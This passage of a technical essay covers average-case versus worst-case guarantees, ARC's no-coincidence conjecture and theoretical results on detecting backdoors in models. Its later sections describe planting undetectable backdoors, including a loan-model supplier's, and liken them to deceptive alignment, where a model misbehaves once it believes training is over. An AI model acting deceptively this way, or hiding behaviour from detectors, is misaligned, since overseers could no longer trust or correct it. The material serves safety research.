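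The noise also has to be real, and the opponent must not be able to predict or react to it. Linear programs already make this difficult, because many of their numbers are exactly zero. If a pump isn't connected to a tank, the number linking them is zero, and adding noise to it describes a plant with a small leak between them, which isn't the engineer's plant. A developer who excludes fragile failures from W should therefore be able to say what disturbs the inputs during use, or add the disturbance deliberately.

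### When random cases are as hard as the worst

For some problems, a program that works on random inputs can help solve the problem on every input. The permanent is one example. Suppose a program computes permanents of n × n matrices modulo a prime p larger than n + 1, and it is right on most matrices but wrong on a few. Someone wants the permanent of a particular matrix A, which may be one the program gets wrong.

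To find the permanent of an n × n matrix A, one can draw a random matrix B and run the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own, so an opponent who chose A has no influence over any single input. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

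Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and suppose B comes out with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The permanents of A + B, A + 2B and A + 3B are 20, 32 and 46. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at zero is three times the first minus three times the second plus the third:

60 − 96 + 46 = 10.

This method turns ordinary testing into something close to a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a tester checks the program on 3,300 random 10 × 10 matrices and finds no mistakes. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, the program's error rate on random matrices is below about 0.09 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The method runs the program 11 times, so for every matrix A, including one chosen by an adversary, it gives the wrong answer at most 1 percent of the time. Repeating the method with fresh random matrices and taking the majority answer reduces the error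 rate further.

Cryptographers want such reductions for the opposite reason. A cipher chooses its keys at random, so it isn't secure if only a few keys are hard to break. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed how to get hard random instances from lattices. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. For example, the vectors (1001, 1000) and (1000, 999) are each more than 1,400 units long, but 1,000 of the second minus 999 of the first gives (1, 0). Such short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody has published an efficient method that works for every lattice in hundreds of dimensions.

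In Ajtai's random problem, the solver gets a table of random numbers modulo q and has to find small whole numbers, not all zero, such that multiplying each column by one of them and adding the results gives zero modulo q. Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve a reasonable share of these tables could find fairly short vectors in every lattice. The reduction randomly combines vectors from the given lattice to produce a table that looks uniformly random, uses the solution to build shorter lattice vectors, and repeats the process. So if finding such vectors is hard for even one family of lattices, solving the random tables is hard too.

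The reduction finds only fairly short vectors, meaning those within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible, and theorists have evidence that this easier task isn't NP-hard for the factors cryptographers use. A similar reduction from an NP-complete problem may not exist. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2006 that one broad kind, which fixes all its questions in advance, would have consequences that most complexity theorists reject.

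When a reduction exists, covering every case is hardly more difficult than covering most random ones, so there is little reason to choose the smaller admissible set. But these reductions depend on special structure, such as the fact that the permanents of related matrices all lie on one polynomial. Nobody knows a similar rule by which a chatbot's answers to random prompts would determine its answer to the worst prompt, so for chatbots the choice of W makes a large difference.

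### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a conjecture that mixes the two kinds of guarantee. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11 percent of the digits of π were threes instead of 10 percent, Gowers would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

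The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is a network of logic gates that never sends two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. (This P is unrelated to the class P.)

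The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time and receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with the property, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To see why the property is surprising, treat a random circuit as a random permutation of the 2³ⁿ possible strings. The last n bits of the input are fixed at zero and the other 2n are free, so 2²ⁿ inputs could break the property. Each one leads to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Treating these events as roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

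(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 5 this is about 10⁻¹⁴, and for n = 10 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits, and the chance that any given one has the property by coincidence is about 2^(−1.5 million), which is too small for chance to produce even one. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure like this that a short π can describe.

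ARC's first version of the conjecture was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. That version failed because many natural random circuits are constant, so it isn't surprising for a circuit to always output 1. The verifier could also have ignored the advice and tried a few inputs.

ARC also proved a version for graphs, in which the coincidence is having far too many triangles, but the researchers found it uninteresting because graphs of this kind are too simple. The choice of random circuits can also make the problem trivial. A commenter noted that circuits made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always send all zeros to all zeros. This means none of them has the property, so V could reject them all.

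### From 99 percent to 100

The conjecture is much weaker than NP = coNP, but only because V is allowed some mistakes. Checking the property is coNP-complete, by reduction from the coNP-complete problem of checking that a circuit never outputs 1. Given any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, we can build a reversible circuit C that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C leaves its input unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so C has the property if and only if D never outputs 1.

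If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99 percent of random ones, a π that V accepts would be a short certificate for a coNP-complete problem, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such certificates exist and a verifier can check them.

ARC's researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but expect the conjecture to be true. They explain how both can hold by comparing circuits to long random strings of bits. Almost all such strings contain between 49.9 and 50.1 percent zeros, but a few don't. Similarly, V can accept any circuit with a suspicious pattern, since few random circuits have one.

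Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. The property concerns inputs whose last n bits are zero, and the first n bits don't affect the end of the output. Only the middle n bits matter, so there are 2ⁿ chances to break the property, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the property holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. V can accept all circuits of this kind and be wrong on about 63 percent of them, because they are a tiny share of all circuits. A verifier that had to be right every time would need to distinguish the circuits that have the property from those that don't.

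*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post, examines how close to 100 percent the figure could go. It shows that, under an extra assumption about how one problem translates into another, any verifier for the original conjecture yields others that wrongly accept as small a share of circuits as desired. Their running time may grow exponentially as that share shrinks. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so if the running time grew only with the logarithm of one over the share, a polynomial-time verifier could make the share too small to contain even one circuit, and NP would equal coNP.

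### Why ARC cares

Trained networks also have a surprising property, in that they predict their training data far better than networks with random weights would. ARC wants explanations of such properties that an algorithm can use to estimate how often a network will fail catastrophically, even if people can't understand the explanations. ARC expects them to exist because it expects every outrageous coincidence to have a reason. It says it might lose faith in this principle and change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

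The Alignment Research Center describes one version of the plan as turning worst-case instances into average-case ones. A trained network is very atypical of the random weights that training starts from, but it may be a typical result of some process that a short program can describe. If so, an estimator that works on average over that process's results would have a good chance of working on this network. It could still fail on a network that is unusual even for its own training process, because it is an average-case method.

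The conjecture would not supply such an estimator by itself. If it is true, good advice exists, but finding that advice could be infeasible, as finding a certificate for a problem in NP can be. ARC hopes to collect the advice during training, while the structure is forming. V's acceptance would also be weaker than a proof, as the circuits that leave n bits alone show.

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) discussion of the conjecture, one of its researchers acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. One commenter argued that most truths about arbitrary programs have no explanation shorter than running them. For example, there may be no deeper reason why a random program with a 15,000-bit description hasn't stopped after 15,000 steps. ARC replied that a program running that long isn't an outrageous coincidence, whereas the chance of P(C) is so small that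 no circuit should have that property by luck.

That answers the example but doesn't prove the conjecture, since the figure e^(−2ⁿ) comes from treating circuits as random permutations. ARC's researchers also report that small circuits with the property have obvious structure. This is modest support for the conjecture, because any structure in a small circuit is easy to find.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved, refuted or replaced the conjecture. If fewer than 1 percent of random circuits have the property, a refutation would also settle P versus NP. Under that condition, the conjecture would hold if NP equalled coNP, so refuting it would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. ARC's researchers suspect that the conjecture is true but can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property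 purely by luck.

ARC has not worked directly on the conjecture for some time, although the underlying principle is still part of its research plan. It hopes to find a particular verifier that works well, even if nobody can prove that it always does. Its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and they say that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

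## Backdoor detection under different limits on the attacker

ARC has proved much more about the narrower problem of detecting when an input activates a backdoor trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Changing one rule can turn the defender's task from easy to impossible.

### The rules

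The functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Both players have to use functions from an agreed class, such as all decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger x* comes up at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a modified function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D can be at most ε.
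4. After a coin flip, the defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives, run it, and draw more inputs from D, but it never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start. Guessing wins half the time, so a useful strategy has to win more often than that.

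The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if there is one strategy such that, for every D and f,

E over x* of [min over f* of P(defender wins)] ≥ 1 − δ.

This guarantee is worst-case over the distribution and both functions but average-case over the trigger. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger but can then choose f* to fit it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) maps the game onto deceptive alignment. D stands for the training inputs, f for a model that would cooperate everywhere, and f* for a deceptive model. The trigger is an input that convinces the deceptive model that training is over. The paper describes the attacker as a worst-case assumption about the training process.

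### Judging a model without an input

The defender gets a particular input to judge because judging a model without one can be hopeless. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a supplier to train a loan-approval model. The supplier plants a backdoor, then sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

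Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test of the model's answers reveals it. For some simple kinds of network, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. The bank also can't rule out a backdoor by checking that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because the supplier may have tampered with the random numbers used in training.

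A defender who sees each input as it arrives can do more. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels a backdoor that relies on small enough changes to the input. But the bank has to know roughly how large the changes are, and a supplier who knows how much noise the bank adds can make larger changes.

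### If the attacker sees the trigger first

Suppose the class consists of keypads, each of which opens for exactly one 20-bit code. There are about a million codes, all equally likely. The class is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1.

Under the normal rules, the attacker first chooses an original keypad. The trigger is then a random code, which almost certainly doesn't open it. The modified keypad has to respond differently to the trigger, so it must open. The defender can therefore say "trigger" whenever the code opens the keypad it receives. This strategy is wrong about once in a million rounds.

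If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original keypad, it can choose an original that opens only for the trigger and a modified keypad that opens only for some other random code. The two keypads still agree on all but two codes. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender receives a keypad that opens for one random code, along with an unrelated random code, so it can't do better than guessing, however much computation it uses.

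This attacker has removed an exception instead of adding one. An attacker who chooses the trigger outright has the same advantage. It can take any two functions that nearly always agree and pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, so there is nothing to show which function is the original.

### A random trigger and unlimited computation

With a random trigger and no limit on the defender's computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

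max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε times a factor that stays between two positive constants. Their proof puts the factor between about ½ and 15. For a VC dimension of 1,000, this gives the following bounds:

| ε | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 95% |
| 1/999 or more | 50% | 50% |

The upper bounds come from a specific attack. Let ε be 10⁻⁵. Because the VC dimension is 1,000, the attacker can find 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every way. It gives 999 of them a probability of 10⁻⁵ each and puts the remaining 99 percent on the last one. It labels the 999 inputs at random to get f. If the trigger is one of them, it flips that label to get f*. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the defender can only guess in those rounds. It knows that the common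 input is never a usable trigger, so it wins the 99 percent of rounds with that input and half of the rest, or 99.5 percent in total.

For the lower bounds, the defender tries to predict the original function's output on the input it has to judge. Let ε be 10⁻⁶. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs and labels them with the function it received. It then makes the prediction from these labels using a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, which has an error rate of at most about d/200,000, or 0.5 percent. If the defender received f*, some labels may differ from those of f, but the chance of this in any one batch is at most 20 percent. The defender repeats the process with 2,000 new batches and says "trigger" if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's output on that input.

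Larger batches would make each prediction more accurate, but they would also be more likely to contain inputs on which f* differs from f, from which the defender would learn the backdoor. With batches of 200,000, the defender raises a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2 percent of the time, for an average error rate of at most about 1.5 percent.

In another strategy, the defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the one it received, and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. This doesn't involve learning from examples, and the guarantee is only slightly weaker. Christiano and colleagues think approximations of this strategy are more promising for real backdoors, partly because they wouldn't require training a new model from scratch.

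For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, so ε has to be tiny. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε probably is that small, because if a deceptive model often differed from a cooperative one on training inputs, training would remove the difference. That seems right as a rough argument, but the result depends on the actual numbers. If a network has a VC dimension of a billion and is trained on 20 billion examples, a difference on one input in 20 billion would show up about once during training. Taking that rate as ε makes dε 0.05, and the theorem then shows only that the best confidence is between 50 and 97.5 percent.

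### A defender with limited time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders that must finish in polynomial time, against attackers whose ε is below some polynomially small limit. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, and the voting strategy still works. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) has a related result about inputs that an attacker designs to fool a classifier. If the VC dimension grows only polynomially, a defence of polynomial size works however long the attacker computes.

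A class of functions can also be easy to defend without being easy to learn. One example is a class of functions that look completely random, except that each function's description may include one special case. Nobody could learn such a function efficiently, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspect input is the special case. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficiently defendable classes of this sort exist if every program can consult the same random function. They conjecture that similar classes exist without this shared function if one-way functions exist.

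If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can detect backdoors in polynomial-size Boolean circuits more than negligibly better than by guessing. This holds even if f* differs from f only on the trigger. The result matters for AI because such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

A defender with unlimited time would win almost every round of the same game, so the difference in outcome is due entirely to the limit on computation. If the circuits read 128 bits and have descriptions of a million bits, there are at most 2 to the power of one million of them, so the VC dimension is at most a million. With ε at 2⁻¹²⁸, the defender would lose at most about one round in 10³¹.

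The cryptographic assumptions are also essential. If P equalled NP, a defender could take any set of examples generated by a small circuit and quickly find a small circuit that fits them. Circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and the voting strategy would work.

### Small decision trees

Defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after testing k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

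Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99 percent confidence. The defender counts the different bits that the tree tests on the suspect input and says "trigger" if there are 17 or more. Each leaf at that depth receives fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so an honest tree causes a false alarm on less than 1 percent of random inputs.

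The attacker can't easily avoid this check. f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs can have a total probability of at most ε. If ε is one in ten billion and f tests 10 bits on the trigger, f* has to test at least 24 bits on it.

This strategy needs no extra samples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it uses information about how the function reaches its answer. Such defences are harder to find for other classes of function. In a Boolean formula, checking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss the trigger. Thomas Read found a formula with a single hidden exception in which every combination at every gate is common. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which are believed to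 be hard to learn.

### Limits on the attacker and limits on the defender

The cases so far fit in one table:

| Limit on the attacker | Limit on the defender | Class of functions | Can the defender win reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small ε, but sees the trigger before choosing f | None | Keypads | No |
| Random trigger, ε of at least 1/(d − 1) | None | Any with VC dimension d | No |
| Random trigger, ε far below 1/d | None | Any with VC dimension d | Yes |
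| Random trigger, very small ε | Polynomial time | Efficiently learnable | Yes |
| Random trigger, very small ε | Polynomial time | Polynomial-size circuits | No, under standard assumptions |
| Random trigger, very small ε, uniform inputs | About one evaluation | Small decision trees | Yes |

Limiting the attacker removes cases from the admissible set W, which can only help the defender, while limiting the defender's strategies can only hurt the defender.

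Restricting a guarantee to what physics allows limits both the attacker and the defender. For circuits, this leaves the defender worse off, because the attack takes polynomial time while the defence that would beat it takes exponential time. So going from logical to physical possibility can make a solvable problem unsolvable. This is consistent with the rule that a smaller W never makes a guarantee harder to meet, because that rule assumes the developer's options stay the same.

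### Where the analogy with deception fails

Deceptive alignment involves no attacker, so a backdoor would have to arise from ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center considers it rather unlikely that such training would produce anything as precise as the circuits in its impossibility proof. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes other backdoors that rely on obfuscation as still far from practical, even for someone who builds them on purpose. The circuits in the proof therefore seem to be physically possible but probably excluded by the regularities of machine learning.

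ARC still takes the result seriously, because a network can be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers can't yet follow most of what happens inside trained networks, and a deceptive model might be hard to read even if no cryptography was used to hide its deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesizes that standard safety training could act as the attacker.

The encouraging theorem doesn't transfer well either. It assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is still in training. The voting strategy also trains new models, which might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a developer trains 11 new models, and every deceptive one would misbehave on the same inputs. If each has a 20 percent chance of being deceptive, independently of the others, most of them will be deceptive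 only about 1 percent of the time. If the chance is 60 percent, most will be deceptive about 75 percent of the time. The vote is therefore reliable only if training usually produces cooperative models, and a developer who knew that would have much less need for the vote.

However, the defender in the game can't watch training, which ARC hopes to do with real models. Watching training could make a difference, because the attacker in the circuit proof relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognize the trigger. ARC has proposed new versions of the game. In one, the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. In another, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This version would be closer to deception, since the trigger would no longer be random.

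### Other ways to limit the attacker

In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the task and the input is drawn at random. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the attacker instead chooses the input, and the task comes from nature. The paper shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one.

Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the suspect input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates to the suspect input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The method resembles computing a matrix's permanent from the permanents of random matrices, and it works for any input the attacker picks.

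The defence can multiply errors by up to 20n for inputs with n features. With 100 features, a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001 yields answers accurate to within 2. The defence also requires the task to be close to linear. Similar defences exist for some other simple tasks, but nobody has shown that anything like "answer this user helpfully" has the necessary structure.

Another option is to limit how the attacker inserts the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of some examples. This attacker can install a backdoor only if training learns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either, so the obstacle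 in ARC's circuit theorem doesn't arise.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both the backdoored models and the defender's models were then about 50 percent accurate on new inputs, although the backdoored models got 82 to 87 percent of their training examples right. For three attacks from earlier research, the backdoored models and the defender's models were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy.

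However, the defender needs representative, correctly labeled examples of triggers. Kaneko found that an existing method for recovering triggers from a model could supply these examples when a trigger combined a few strings, but usually failed when it combined ten. A developer worried about deception may have no examples until the model first misbehaves. The trigger also might not appear anywhere in the training data, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover that case.

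Bogdanov and colleagues let the attacker tamper with training's random choices instead, and get a worse result for defenders. They study deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and whose other layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor for turning any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output. The weights of honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. If the distributions differ by 2 percent in total variation distance, the best possible detector is right 51 percent of the time.

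Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. An exhaustive search would find them, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can. A guarantee that no such pair exists would therefore be false for both honest and backdoored networks. A guarantee that no efficient attacker can find one would hold for honest networks but fail for backdoored ones, because the trainer already knows how to find a pair.
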